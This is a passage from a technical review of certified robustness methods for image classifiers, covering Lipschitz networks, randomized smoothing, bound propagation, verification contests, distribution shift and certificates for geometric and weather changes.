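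Hu and colleagues trained two ImageNet networks that allow a better-controlled comparison. The networks have the same design, size and training images, and differ mainly in the radius they were meant to certify. Clean accuracy was 16 points lower for the network meant to certify a radius of 1 than for the one meant to certify 36/255.

Lipschitz networks lose accuracy at large certified radii because they can't rely on small differences between images. With a Lipschitz bound of 1, a certificate at radius 1 requires a margin of at least 1, and the network can't get that margin from details that a smaller change would erase. For example, ImageNet includes more than a hundred breeds of dog, and some of them differ in fine, low-contrast details of the coat. An ordinary network can amplify these details until they determine its prediction, but a network with a Lipschitz bound of 1 can't.

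Smoothing lowers accuracy because the classifier has to recognise images through added noise. A standard deviation of σ = 0.5 is 127 grey levels, half the brightness range, and larger radii need more noise. Networks trained for bound propagation lose accuracy because training must keep the computed ranges narrow, which steers it away from networks that are robust but hard to prove robust.

A shortage of training data worsens the tradeoff between clean and certified accuracy. When Hu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 without generated images, a fourfold increase in parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5 to 85.0 percent but lowered certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 from 45.9 to 43.3 percent. They attribute this to robust overfitting, in which a network becomes robust around its training images but not around new ones. Adding generated images reversed the decline.

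Ian Goodfellow's rule for weighing lost clean accuracy against accuracy gained under attack gives a rough idea of whether the trade is worthwhile. Suppose attackers always fool the uncertified ImageNet classifier, an assumption that favors the certified one. LipNeXt at 36/255 loses 34 points of clean accuracy and is guaranteed to gain 41.2 under attack, so it is more accurate overall only if attackers have tampered with more than 34 / (34 + 41.2), or 45 percent, of all images. If it also withstood every attack on the images it has no certificate for, the threshold would still be 37 percent. On CIFAR-10 at the same radius, the threshold is about 8 percent.

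No camera on a public road faces attacks in 45 percent of its frames. A designer who fears one deliberate crash more than many random mistakes might still accept lower accuracy in exchange for certified robustness, but a network that misreads 43 percent of ordinary photographs makes many random mistakes, and those cause crashes too.

### Whether the cost is unavoidable

Mangal and colleagues' claim that well-separated classes involve no trade-off in principle has a short proof when there are only two classes. Suppose that every picture of a dog lies at least 2ε away from every picture of a cat. Define the score of an image x as

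s(x) = ½ × (distance to the nearest cat picture − distance to the nearest dog picture),

and answer "dog" whenever the score is positive. Moving x by one unit changes each of the two distances by at most one, so the score changes by at most one, which means its Lipschitz bound is 1. A dog picture is at distance zero from the nearest dog picture and at least 2ε from the nearest cat picture, so its score is at least ε. Dividing the score by the Lipschitz bound gives a certified radius of at least ε. The same holds for cats with the signs reversed. This classifier never makes a mistake, is robust out to ε at every real picture, and comes with a simple proof of both.

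The assumption looks easy to satisfy at current radii. A radius of 1 requires photographs with different labels to be 2 apart in L2, and two photographs whose pixel values typically differ by ten grey levels are 15 apart. The assumption could fail for photographs that contain both a dog and a cat, or for near-duplicates with different labels, but those are a small part of most collections.

The classifier needs access to every possible picture of a dog or a cat, which no real network has. Poor experimental results can't refute the theorem, but experiments can test whether training gets closer to that classifier as networks grow.

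Hu and colleagues ran such a test at radius 1 on 400 of ImageNet's classes. They kept the network at 32 layers and made each layer wider, which raised the number of parameters about sixteenfold, to one billion. Clean accuracy rose from 40.5 to 51.7 percent and certified accuracy from 22.9 to 30.0 percent. Each doubling of the parameters added 1.6 to 2.0 points of certified accuracy, with no sign of levelling off. This partly supports Mangal and colleagues, because under a strict trade-off one figure would have fallen as the other rose.

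Still, the gap between clean and certified accuracy grew from 17.6 to 21.7 points, and the share of correctly classified images that were also certified rose only from 57 to 58 percent. Extra depth helped less than extra width, and going from 64 to 128 layers left certified accuracy almost unchanged. The pattern is similar on CIFAR-10, even with generated data. Doubling the parameters from 256 to 512 million added 4.5 points of clean accuracy but only 0.9 points of certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255.

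On the full set of ImageNet classes, going from one to two billion parameters added 1.3 points of certified accuracy at radius 1. If every further doubling added the same amount, reaching 50 percent would take about 21 more doublings, or a network two million times as large. Such a long extrapolation is unreliable, and a better design or more data could make accuracy rise faster. Still, size alone is unlikely to close the gap. The theorem is probably right about what is possible, but it is of little help in achieving it.

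### Computing cost

Smoothing takes the most computation of any method. With 100,000 noisy copies of each frame, a camera that delivers 30 frames per second would require three million classifications per second. At the speed Cohen and colleagues measured in 2019, 110 seconds per picture, one camera would need 3,300 graphics cards. Cullen and colleagues point out that the copies don't depend on each other, so any number of processors can share the work, and each needs only enough memory to hold the model. Graphics cards have also become much faster, but even with a hundredfold speed-up, each camera would need 33 of them.

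A designer could use fewer copies and accept smaller radii. If every copy gets the same label and the permitted error is 0.1 percent, the largest possible radius is 3.8σ with 100,000 copies, 2.5σ with 1,000 and 1.5σ with 100. At σ = 0.5, a hundred copies per frame could certify a radius of up to 0.75, and a car could plausibly carry the hardware to process them. Typical radii would be smaller because the votes on real images are seldom unanimous.

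A camera at 30 frames per second takes 108,000 frames an hour, so a permitted error of 0.1 percent per frame allows about 108 false certificates an hour. Tightening the limit to one in a billion lowers the largest radius only from 3.8σ to 3.5σ with 100,000 copies, but from 1.5σ to 0.9σ with 100 copies. A stricter limit therefore reduces the radius more when fewer copies are used to save computation.

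Lipschitz methods avoid this problem because they need only one run of the network per frame, but the network itself can be large. The largest LipNeXt takes up about four gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Training it takes about 18 minutes per pass through ImageNet on a machine with eight high-end graphics cards. That is comparable to the time for much smaller earlier networks, and a large company could easily afford it.

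Bound propagation with case-splitting can be slow even on small images. Kaulen gave the leading verification software, α,β-CROWN, up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 image tasks, and it ran out of time on 2,994 of them. Such timeouts can substantially affect the results. On CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity radius of 2/255, the wider of two networks had higher clean accuracy (85.4 against 83.5 percent) but lower certified accuracy (60.3 against 66.0 percent). The software left 14.3 percent of the wider network's tasks undecided, compared with 6.6 percent for the narrower one. If all the undecided images are robust, the wider network's robust accuracy is 74.6 percent and the narrower one's is 72.6 percent. Nobody has finished the computation, so it is not known which network is more robust.

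In the annual contest for neural network verification software, each task consists of a network, a property to prove or disprove, and a time limit. Most groups of tasks have a combined limit of six hours or less. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN won by solving 2,575 tasks in the main track, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. It won again in 2026, solving 3,164 of 3,373 tasks, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The main track had grown from 16 groups of tasks to 24, which partly explains the higher total. A newcomer, Vibecheck, came second with 3,108. Two researchers had built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, which suggests that good verification software is becoming much easier to write.

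Solving 94 percent of the tasks sounds close to finished, but the mix of tasks matters:

- Nearly a third of them, 1,080, concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each.
- The traffic-sign tasks use pictures of at most 64 by 64 pixels, and only three pictures for each of three networks.
- The two vision transformers, examples of the design behind many current vision systems, have fewer than 80,000 parameters each, and their makers shrank them on purpose to make verification feasible.
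- The one full-size ImageNet classifier has 138 million parameters but accounts for only 18 tasks, some of which let the attacker change a single pixel.

The share of tasks solved in the contest is not a certified accuracy, because a counterexample also counts as a solution and the organisers of several image groups had removed the pictures that a simple method could already verify. The contest also doesn't help anyone choose between families of methods. Cullen and colleagues note that it excludes smoothing and Lipschitz certificates, and they know of few comparisons of required computation that include them.

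### What would settle whether radii can become useful

The most informative next experiment is to train LipNeXt on a very large collection of captioned images, which Hu and colleagues mention as future work. LipNeXt's ImageNet networks learned from a little over a million images, while the best uncertified classifiers learned from billions. If a shortage of data is the main cause of the loss of accuracy, a LipNeXt trained on billions of images should approach 90 percent clean accuracy at radius 1, with certified accuracy only a few points lower.

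The harder test would be a radius of about 15 on a 224-by-224 picture, which allows every value to change by ten grey levels and so includes some changes that a person can see. If a network kept most of its accuracy at that radius, on road scenes and at a camera's frame rate, the objection that certified radii are too small to matter would no longer hold. If more data instead raised clean accuracy but left certified accuracy at radius 1 near 30 percent, it would be hard to keep blaming the data, and researchers would need a different training or proof method before larger radii were worth attempting.

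## Whether certified models hold up when images change naturally

Hu and colleagues and Kaulen measured certified accuracy on standard test sets, whose images resemble the training images. A deployed camera records streets, weather and lighting that the training images lacked. Mangal and colleagues' lower bound on accuracy under attack holds only for images from the same source as the test set, so researchers have to measure how certified networks perform in these new conditions. They have mostly found that certified networks do no better than ordinary ones on new photographs and perform poorly with fog and changes of light, though they often handle blur and fine noise better than ordinary networks do.

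### Natural shifts and common corruptions

In natural distribution shift, images differ without anyone having edited them. Researchers study it by collecting new photographs. For ImageNetV2, they repeated the procedure used to create ImageNet's test set. For ObjectNet, they photographed objects from various angles and against various backgrounds.

A common corruption is a synthetic imitation of an image defect. The usual set has 15 kinds, including fog, frost, motion blur and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. The benchmark *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) applies this set to models that outline or locate objects. Corruptions are popular because they take less work than collecting new photographs. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) point out in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* that experimenters can corrupt images that already have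 labels, whereas they would have to find and label new ones.

In the largest comparison, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions, covering natural shifts, corruptions and adversarial attacks. People classify pictures from ImageNet and the newer ImageNetV2 about equally well, so harder pictures are probably not the reason when a network scores lower on ImageNetV2.

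### Effective and relative robustness

Networks that score higher on ImageNet also score higher on new photographs. Among the 78 ordinary networks that Taori and colleagues tested, clean accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. A training method can therefore look as if it improves robustness when it has only improved accuracy in general. To separate the two, they fitted a line through the ordinary networks and measured how far above it another network lies:

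effective robustness = accuracy on shifted images − accuracy that the line predicts from clean accuracy.

This measure can also mislead, because a method might lift a network above the line while lowering both of its accuracies. They therefore added a second measure, which compares a network with its own untreated version:

relative robustness = shifted accuracy with the method − shifted accuracy without it.

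Suppose ordinary networks with 76 percent clean accuracy score 64 percent on some new photographs, and ordinary networks with 66 percent clean accuracy score 53 percent. An engineer retrains one of the more accurate networks to resist attacks, and it then scores 66 percent on clean images and 57 percent on the new photographs. Its effective robustness is 57 − 53 = +4 points, measured against ordinary networks with the same clean accuracy. Its relative robustness is 57 − 64 = −7 points, measured against its own score before retraining. Relative robustness should matter more to someone choosing a network for a car.

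### Smoothed networks on new photographs

Taori and colleagues found that most methods for improving robustness had almost no effect on the natural shifts they tested. Across the networks with some special training, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 correlated at −0.05 with effective robustness to attacks and at 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions.

Their collection included nine networks that other researchers had trained for randomized smoothing. All nine are ResNet-50s, a common design of moderate size. The table shows three of them, which Cohen and colleagues trained on images with added Gaussian noise, and a ResNet-50 trained without noise. The last column is accuracy on corrupted images divided by clean accuracy.

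| Noise in training (σ) | Clean accuracy | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 | Accuracy on corrupted images | Share of clean accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.7% | +0.3 points | 41.8% | 55% |
| 0.25 | 70.3% | +0.3 points | 40.7% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 64.2% | 0.0 points | 39.8% | 62% |
| 1 | 53.1% | +0.1 points | 34.9% | 66% |

On ImageNetV2, the noise-trained networks are almost exactly as accurate as ordinary networks with the same accuracy on the original ImageNet test set. A network that loses 22 points of clean accuracy to achieve the largest certified radii therefore loses roughly as much on new photographs. The other six smoothed networks were also trained on adversarial examples, and their effective robustness (how far their accuracy is above or below that of comparable ordinary networks) ranged from −0.45 to +0.23 points.

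All nine smoothed networks score lower on corrupted images than the network trained without noise, even though they were trained on random noise and the corruptions include several kinds of it. Their relative robustness to corruptions, as defined above, is therefore negative. Their effective robustness is positive, because they far outperform ordinary networks of similar clean accuracy. AlexNet, an early network with a clean accuracy of 56.5 percent, scores only 21.6 percent on the corrupted images. The smoothed networks trained with more noise also keep a larger share of their clean accuracy.

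Taori and colleagues do not state whether they ran these networks on noisy copies of each picture and took a majority vote, as a smoothing certificate requires, or ran them once per picture. The numbers are therefore better evidence about the training than about the certified system as a whole. Voting seems unlikely to reverse the result, since adding noise to a picture removes information from it.

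### Video frames and drawings

Among natural shifts, the differences between consecutive video frames are most like the small changes that certificates cover. Taori and colleagues used two sets of frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. Each test consists of one frame and up to 20 neighbouring frames that look much the same to a person, and a network fails if it misclassifies any of them.

Adversarially trained networks have no certificates but aim at the same pixel-norm property. Their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points on the first set and 4.9 on the second, meaning they changed their answers between similar frames less often than their clean accuracy would suggest. For the ResNet-50 versions, however, relative robustness averaged −8.5 points on the first set and −0.7 on the second. The ordinary network was less consistent across similar frames, but it had much higher clean accuracy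 and still got more of the difficult frames right on the first set. The second set has only 2,530 starting frames, so the 0.7-point difference could easily be chance.

This gives some support to Mangal and colleagues, who expect pixel-norm robustness to bring other benefits. Stable classification between frames is useful in a car, where a sign whose predicted class keeps switching between two options could confuse the planning software. If researchers can reduce the loss of clean accuracy, the net effect on video could become positive.

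More surprisingly, one adversarially trained network recognised more drawings, paintings and sculptures of ImageNet's objects than its ordinary counterpart did. On these images, its effective robustness was 22.7 points and its relative robustness was 5.7. A likely reason is that adversarial training discourages a network from relying on fine texture, which drawings lack. This improvement probably matters little for road cameras, which rarely need to recognise artworks.

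### Fog, frost and shrinking certificates

In *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021) measured how corrupting test images affects the certificates themselves. They ran randomized smoothing on the corrupted images and recorded the average certified radius, counting a misclassified image as zero. For the networks they tested, the average radius on CIFAR-10 fell by up to 54 percent at the highest severity of fog, frost, snow, brightness and contrast changes. It fell much less for noise, pixelation and JPEG compression.

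These certificates are computed afresh around the corrupted image. The original image's certificate does not cover it, because fog moves a picture far outside the certified radius. Even brightening a CIFAR-10 image by ten grey levels moves it an L2 distance of 2.2, while smoothing with σ = 0.25, the setting they used, cannot certify a radius much above 0.95.

Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by spatial frequency. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are broad changes of light and dark across the picture, and high frequencies are differences between neighbouring pixels. Fog and contrast changes mostly affect the low frequencies, and random noise affects all of them equally. To test the networks one frequency at a time, they did the following:

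1. They took a single wave pattern, scaled it to an L2 size of 4 and added it to every test image.
2. They computed the average certified radius on the altered images.
3. They repeated this for every frequency and plotted the results as a map.

All three training methods gave average radii below 0.3 for low and middle frequencies and much larger ones for high frequencies. Every added pattern had the same L2 size, so the size of the change does not explain the difference. Natural images have most of their strength in the low frequencies and very little in the high ones. Gaussian noise therefore swamps the fine detail in a training picture but leaves the broad shapes visible, and the network learns to depend on those shapes, which fog alters.

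To correct this, they designed a training method called FourierMix. It randomly alters each frequency of a training picture in proportion to that frequency's strength, mixes in shifted or rotated copies, and penalises the network when its predictions differ between versions of the same picture. The table gives average certified radii before and after.

| Test images | Training | Clean | Noise, pixelation, JPEG | Blur and distortion | Weather and lighting |
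|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Noise only | 0.461 | 0.435 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| CIFAR-10 | FourierMix | 0.535 | 0.521 | 0.473 | 0.384 |
| ImageNet | Noise only | 0.600 | 0.385 | 0.228 | 0.155 |
| ImageNet | FourierMix | 0.750 | 0.567 | 0.387 | 0.239 |

FourierMix raised the certified radius on both clean and changed images, so the gap between them narrowed only a little. With FourierMix, weather and lighting changes reduced the clean radius by 28 percent instead of 35 on CIFAR-10, and by 68 percent instead of 74 on ImageNet. A simpler penalty for inconsistent answers, used without FourierMix's images, produced more than half of the weather and lighting gain on CIFAR-10 and about three quarters of it on ImageNet. Balancing the frequencies seems sound, but it solved only a small part of the problem.

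The ImageNet figures would be a serious problem for a vehicle that uses only certified predictions. If it requires a radius of 0.5 and the average radius in bad weather is 0.155, at most 31 percent of images (0.155 / 0.5) can be both correct and certified at that radius, because each such image adds at least 0.5 to the total. The system would have to fall back on slowing down or calling a human for most frames in the weather when a driver most wants help.

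A certified radius can shrink while the prediction stays correct, which weakens one of Sun and colleagues' comparisons. They note that networks without certificates, trained by other methods to be robust, kept a high accuracy on the same corruptions, and they conclude that the corruptions are not too difficult. The high accuracy does show that the images remain recognisable, but it doesn't measure the certified radius. With σ = 0.25, if the share of noisy copies classified correctly drops from 99 to 90 percent, the radius drops from 0.58 to 0.32, a loss of 45 percent, and the prediction is still correct. A fall of 54 percent in the average radius is bad for anyone relying on the certificate, but it doesn't mean that the network misclassified half of the foggy pictures.

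### Gains on corrupted digits

Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *CTBENCH*. They trained networks with several bound-propagation methods, tuned each method carefully, and tested the networks on corrupted versions of MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 images that they had not been trained on. On the digits, certified training beat ordinary training on most of the 15 corruptions, sometimes by a wide margin, but failed on brightness. On CIFAR-10, it helped with blur, noise and pixelation but left networks less resilient than ordinary ones to changes in brightness and contrast.

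Their score is accuracy on corrupted images divided by accuracy on clean images, shown in the last column of the table of smoothed networks. It rises from 55 to 66 percent as accuracy on corrupted images falls from 41.8 to 34.9 percent, so a higher score doesn't always mean a better classifier.

Certified and ordinary networks both classify about 99 percent of clean digits correctly, so a higher score on digits means more correct answers. Clean accuracy differs much more on CIFAR-10, where ordinary training gave 91.3 percent and the most accurate certified method gave 54.3 percent at an L-infinity radius of 8/255. An ordinary network that keeps only 60 percent of its accuracy under some corruption still classifies 54.8 percent of images correctly, so the certified network could not beat it even if the corruption did no harm. At a radius of 2/255, the best certified method had 78.8 percent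 clean accuracy, so it could beat an ordinary network. If the ordinary network keeps 80 percent of its accuracy, the certified one would have to keep about 93 percent of its own to match it.

The networks with the highest certified accuracy did not reliably handle corruptions best. This suggests that the benefit comes from something all these training methods share, such as making the network respond more smoothly, and that further improving certificates may not increase it.

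### Why the studies seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each group measured. Taori and colleagues counted correct answers, Sun and colleagues averaged certified radii, and Mao and colleagues measured the share of accuracy that remained. The groups also studied different kinds of certificate, as smoothing certifies L2 distances and the bound-propagation networks targeted L-infinity distances.

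The results mostly agree that fine-grained changes such as noise do little harm to networks trained for pixel-norm robustness, while broad changes in lighting do a lot. Taori and colleagues also saw adversarially trained networks get worse on low-contrast images. Their correlations fit the same pattern. Among networks with special training, steadiness on the ImageNet-Vid-Robust frames correlated at 0.84 with resistance to small L-infinity attacks and at about −0.6 with performance under fog or low contrast.

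Mao and colleagues suggest that certified training helps only close to the original image, and that a change of brightness goes too far. Distance alone can't explain the results, because random noise with a standard deviation of ten grey levels moves a CIFAR-10 image as far in L2 as brightening it by ten levels, and certified networks handle noise well. The frequency explanation fits better. Random changes to thousands of pixels largely cancel out when a network adds up broad regions of the image, whereas uniform brightening shifts every pixel the same way, so its effect accumulates. Sun and colleagues demonstrated this weakness only for smoothing, and the claim that it extends to bound propagation is inferred from the similar results.

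The weakness matters more because broad changes may best predict performance on real photographs. Of the corruptions Taori and colleagues tested, brightness had the highest correlation with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, at 0.56. The link may not be causal, since networks trained on brightened images gained almost nothing on new photographs.

Laugros and colleagues partly defend synthetic tests. They sorted 40 corruptions into six groups by whether training on one helps with another, then built test collections that drew equally on every group. Across 21 networks, the accuracy lost on a balanced collection of 18 corruptions correlated at 0.71 to 0.80 with the accuracy lost on five sets of natural images. None of the networks had certificates, and the method does not fully remove the effect of clean accuracy, so part of the correlation may only reflect that better networks do better on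 both kinds of test. Still, a balanced collection would at least prevent a certified network from scoring well just because it handles noise and blur. Engineers can also prove robustness to one specific change. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), such a proof succeeded on 76 of 100 images for mild shearing, but on only 4 when the permitted shearing doubled.

The smoothing results date from 2020 and 2021, and Mao and colleagues first released their results in 2024. All of them predate LipNeXt, and none covers Lipschitz networks, the only family that Mangal and colleagues think is fast enough to check predictions on the road. A LipNeXt model might behave differently, since it is not trained on heavy noise. But it also has to ignore fine details to be certified, so it could easily depend on broad patterns of light too.

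### What has helped since 2020

In 2020, Taori and colleagues found that training on larger and more varied image datasets was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and its effect was small. In their best example, training on 300 million additional images reduced a model's accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points. Another model trained on the same images showed no improvement. When they cut ImageNet to as little as 1/32 of its size, accuracy fell but effective robustness stayed the same, so the number of images alone does not seem to determine robustness.

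A much larger gain came the next year, when OpenAI trained CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, on 400 million captioned images from the web. CLIP and an ordinary ResNet-101 both classified 76.2 percent of ImageNet's test pictures correctly, but on ObjectNet CLIP scored 72.3 percent and the ResNet 32.6. On ImageNetV2, CLIP scored 70.1 percent and the ResNet 64.3. Fang and colleagues showed in 2022 that the variety of the training images, more than the captions, accounted for most of this robustness. By comparison, none of the nine smoothed networks moved more than half a point from the line on ImageNetV2.

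*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared 26 methods using more than 100,000 trained models. Simple data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the pictures, did best overall, and a method that helped with one shift tended to help with others. This is more encouraging than what Taori and colleagues found, although the new comparison used different datasets and concentrated on combinations of shifts. For someone with a limited budget, augmentation and broader data look like a much better use of money than certificates for improving robustness to natural changes.

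Broad training has not removed visual errors. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested 24 models on 522 tasks and attributed 53 percent of the 8,573 failures to errors in visual perception. The most common of these errors was missing a decisive visual cue. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), all eight models failed the same 16 percent of items in all three attempts. Counting was hardest, with 62 percent of its items unsolved.

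Both tests use specially designed tasks, so these figures are weak evidence of how often a model errs on ordinary pictures. Current models also beat people at some visual tasks. In *FlowBench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 85.6 percent of questions about whether any objects were near a given point or how many were. People correctly answered 71.3 percent, although they and the model answered different subsets of the questions.

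### An experiment that could decide the question

Researchers could settle most of this by training pairs of networks with the same design, training images and amount of computation, but training only one of each pair for certification. The pairs should cover smoothing, bound propagation and Lipschitz networks, each at several radii. A third network, trained ordinarily but small enough to match the certified network's clean accuracy, would show whether any advantage of the certified network goes beyond what clean accuracy predicts.

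Suitable photographs already exist in ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, which *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) still used. The experiment would also need driving footage from a city, a season and a camera that are absent from the training data. A large test set would make the accuracy figures more precise. ImageNet-Vid-Robust has only 1,109 starting frames, which gives a standard error of about 1.5 points, while 10,000 independent scenes would reduce it to about half a point.

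The researchers should then repeat the experiment with both networks in each pair trained on hundreds of millions of varied images. Training on such broad data already makes networks considerably more robust to natural changes, and a carmaker would want to know what certified training adds. If the certified networks classified more of the new footage correctly than their ordinary counterparts, Mangal and colleagues would be right that proving the pixel property brings wider benefits. If they only matched the smaller ordinary networks, the threat of deliberate attacks would be a carmaker's only reason to accept the lost accuracy.

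## Certificates for rotation, weather, camera motion and stickers

Fog, glare and a tilted camera change an image far more than any pixel-norm certificate allows, so researchers have certified realistic changes directly. The results are good for brightness, moderate for rotation and small stickers, and poor for camera movement. Each proof also covers only the changes that researchers specified in advance.

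### Describing a change with a few numbers

These methods start with a formula T(x, α) that turns an image x into an altered one. The parameter α is a single number, such as an angle or a brightness offset, or a short list of numbers. A certificate proves that the model F gives the same output for the altered image as for the original, F(T(x, α)) = F(x), for every α in a stated range. An attacker who can only brighten a 224-by-224 colour image chooses one number, whereas a pixel-norm attacker can choose all 150,528 values separately. Because α contains so few numbers, these certificates can cover much larger changes to the image than pixel-norm certificates can.

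Brightness is the easiest case. *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) adapts randomized smoothing by adding a random brightness offset to each copy of the picture instead of random noise to each pixel. Brightening a picture by 10 grey levels and then by 20 is the same as brightening it by 30, so the usual formula for the radius still works, but the radius is now an amount of brightness. If the offsets have a standard deviation of 40 percent of the brightness range, a class that gets slightly over 84 percent of the vote keeps its majority for every offset up to 40 percent. These offsets change the picture by an L2 distance of up to 155, whereas LipNeXt's larger certified radius is 1.

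A camera can't record anything brighter than white, so brightening a picture and then darkening it again loses detail in the sky. The proof does not cover overexposed pictures because it assumes that pixel values can go past white and come back.

### Rotation by up to 30 degrees

Rotation is harder because the pixels of a rotated picture fall between those of the original. Software fills in each new pixel by bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four nearest original pixels. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of one pixel in a handwritten digit rotated by 45 degrees. The four original pixels have weights of about 57, 35, 5 and 3 percent, and the new pixel's value is 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1.

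Interpolation breaks the argument that worked for brightness. Two turns of 15 degrees average the pixels twice, so the result differs slightly from a single turn of 30 degrees. Li and colleagues get around this with ordinary L2 certificates:

1. They rotate the picture to many sample angles between −30 and +30 degrees.
2. At each sample angle, they use randomized smoothing with pixel noise to certify an L2 radius.
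3. They compute an upper limit on the L2 distance between the picture at any angle in the range and the picture at the nearest sample angle.
4. If this limit is smaller than every certified radius, and the class is the same at every sample angle, then no rotation in the range can change it.

For the third step, they measure the distance at a finer set of angles and use a Lipschitz bound to cover the angles in between. On CIFAR-10 they used 556 sample angles, with 200 finer ones between each neighboring pair. The rotation certificate is therefore a series of overlapping pixel-norm certificates, which supports Mangal and colleagues' claim that work on pixel norms carries over to other changes.

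Balunović and colleagues instead bound each pixel's value as the angle changes. At about 6, 11, 23, 29 and 40 degrees, their example pixel has the values 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. They fit a straight line as close as possible to these points without going above any of them. The line starts at 1.07 and falls by 0.0157 per degree. It is not yet a valid lower bound, because at 45 degrees it gives 0.36 and the pixel's value is 0.30. They then use a search with a Lipschitz bound to prove that the line is never more than 0.10 above the pixel's value, so lowering it by 0.10 makes it valid at every angle.

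One method computes a lower and an upper line that bound each pixel's value as a function of the rotation angle, then passes them all to bound-propagation software. Because the lines depend on the same angle, they retain the information that all the pixels turn together. If each pixel had its own separate range, the software would also have to consider impossible pictures in which one pixel has turned by 5 degrees and its neighbour by 40. For rotations of up to 10 degrees on CIFAR-10, the method certified 88 percent of the correctly classified images, compared with 28 percent using separate ranges. The network was 71 percent accurate, so its certified accuracy was about 62 percent.

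### What the ranges and accuracies amount to

Li and colleagues were the first to get useful certificates of this kind on ImageNet, and the table shows their results on 500 pictures. The last column is the accuracy of a network, trained without any defence, under the strongest attack they tried. That network classified 74.4 percent of unmodified pictures correctly.

| Change | Range | Clean accuracy of certified system | Certified accuracy | Ordinary network under attack |
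|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±40% | 72.2% | 70.0% | 18.4% |
| Gaussian blur | standard deviation up to 6 pixels | 59.2% | 51.6% | 8.2% |
| Shift | up to 100 pixels | 72.6% | 50.0% | 46.2% |
| Rotation | ±30° | 46.2% | 30.4% | 37.0% |
| Change of size | ±30% | 50.8% | 26.4% | 49.8% |

The brightness result is impressive because clean accuracy falls by only about two points. But the comparison favors the certified system, since the ordinary network was never trained on altered pictures. A fairer comparison would use an uncertified network trained on brightened pictures.

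Certification does not seem worthwhile for rotation and changes of size. Under the same attacks, the certified system got 37.8 percent of rotated pictures and 36.4 percent of resized ones right, which was less than a percentage point better than the ordinary network on rotation and much worse on size. A proof is also less valuable when only one number can vary. A tester can try every tenth of a degree between −30 and +30 with 601 pictures, so a cleverer attack is unlikely to find new errors.

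Proofs become more useful when several changes happen together. Li and colleagues combined blur, shift, brightness and contrast, with smaller ranges for each. The ordinary network's accuracy fell to 4.0 percent under attack, while the certified system had a certified accuracy of 32.8 percent. Testing every combination of 100 values for each of the five parameters would take ten billion pictures. But computing the certificates takes roughly 200 to 2,000 seconds per ImageNet picture.

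### Camera motion

When a camera moves sideways, nearby objects shift more than distant ones and some objects emerge from behind others, so the new picture can't be computed from the old one alone, as it can when a flat picture is rotated. Hanjiang Hu and colleagues' camera-motion smoothing (2022) therefore uses a dense three-dimensional map of the scene. The method renders the scene from random camera positions near the true one, classifies each picture and returns the most common label. A robot in a mapped building may have such a map, but a car passing new roadworks probably won't.

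The same group used these maps to build a benchmark for the annual verification contest, with 32-by-56-pixel pictures of indoor objects. Kaulen and colleagues give a hundredth of a millimetre and 0.00025 degrees as examples of the permitted camera movements. The benchmark was still in the 2026 contest, and Ladner and colleagues again describe the movements as tiny. The movements probably have to be so small partly because the benchmark gives each pixel a separate range.

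For flat surfaces such as road signs and runways, no map is needed. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) uses a homography, the geometric formula that relates two views of a flat surface and depends on the camera's position and orientation. It bounds each pixel with straight lines, much as Balunović and colleagues do. The proof assumes that the surface is flat, that nothing blocks the view and that engineers have corrected for lens distortion.

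Two of the researchers work at Joby Aviation, an aircraft maker, and the team tested a network that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible. They could certify only 16 percent of the test images for camera shifts of 10 centimetres, and 1 percent for rotations of 1 degree. An aircraft approaching at 60 metres per second covers 10 centimetres in less than two thousandths of a second. They certified no images on the contest's traffic-sign networks for rotations of up to 5 degrees or shifts of up to a metre, although the software ran out of time on many of these tasks.

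These figures are for networks not trained to tolerate camera movement, and such training could improve the results a lot. On the other hand, Durand and colleagues varied one direction or angle at a time, whereas a real camera moves in all six ways at once.

Vehicles can also combine a camera with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. *COMMIT* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2025) extended smoothing to such systems by adding different amounts of noise to each sensor's data. It certified object detection when other vehicles rotate or shift, and the certified results for combined sensors were up to 48 percent higher than for a single sensor. The scenes came from a driving simulator, so the figures depend on how well it imitates real sensors.

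### Weather, light and passing objects

Weather has no simple formula like the one for rotation, so *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) uses blends of images instead. Engineers take an original picture and several altered versions, for example with fog or dust on the lens, and certify every weighted average of them. An equal blend of a clear picture and a foggy one looks roughly like thinner fog, so blending is a reasonable way to describe some kinds of weather.

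*From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) applies blends to a network that finds 23 keypoints, such as a wing tip, on a parked aircraft. Other software uses the keypoints to work out where the aircraft is relative to the camera. Earlier methods gave each keypoint its own error limit, which had to be strict in case all the errors pointed the same way. Luo and Liu set one limit on all the errors together, based on how far off the final position may be. This lets them certify cases where the errors partly cancel out.

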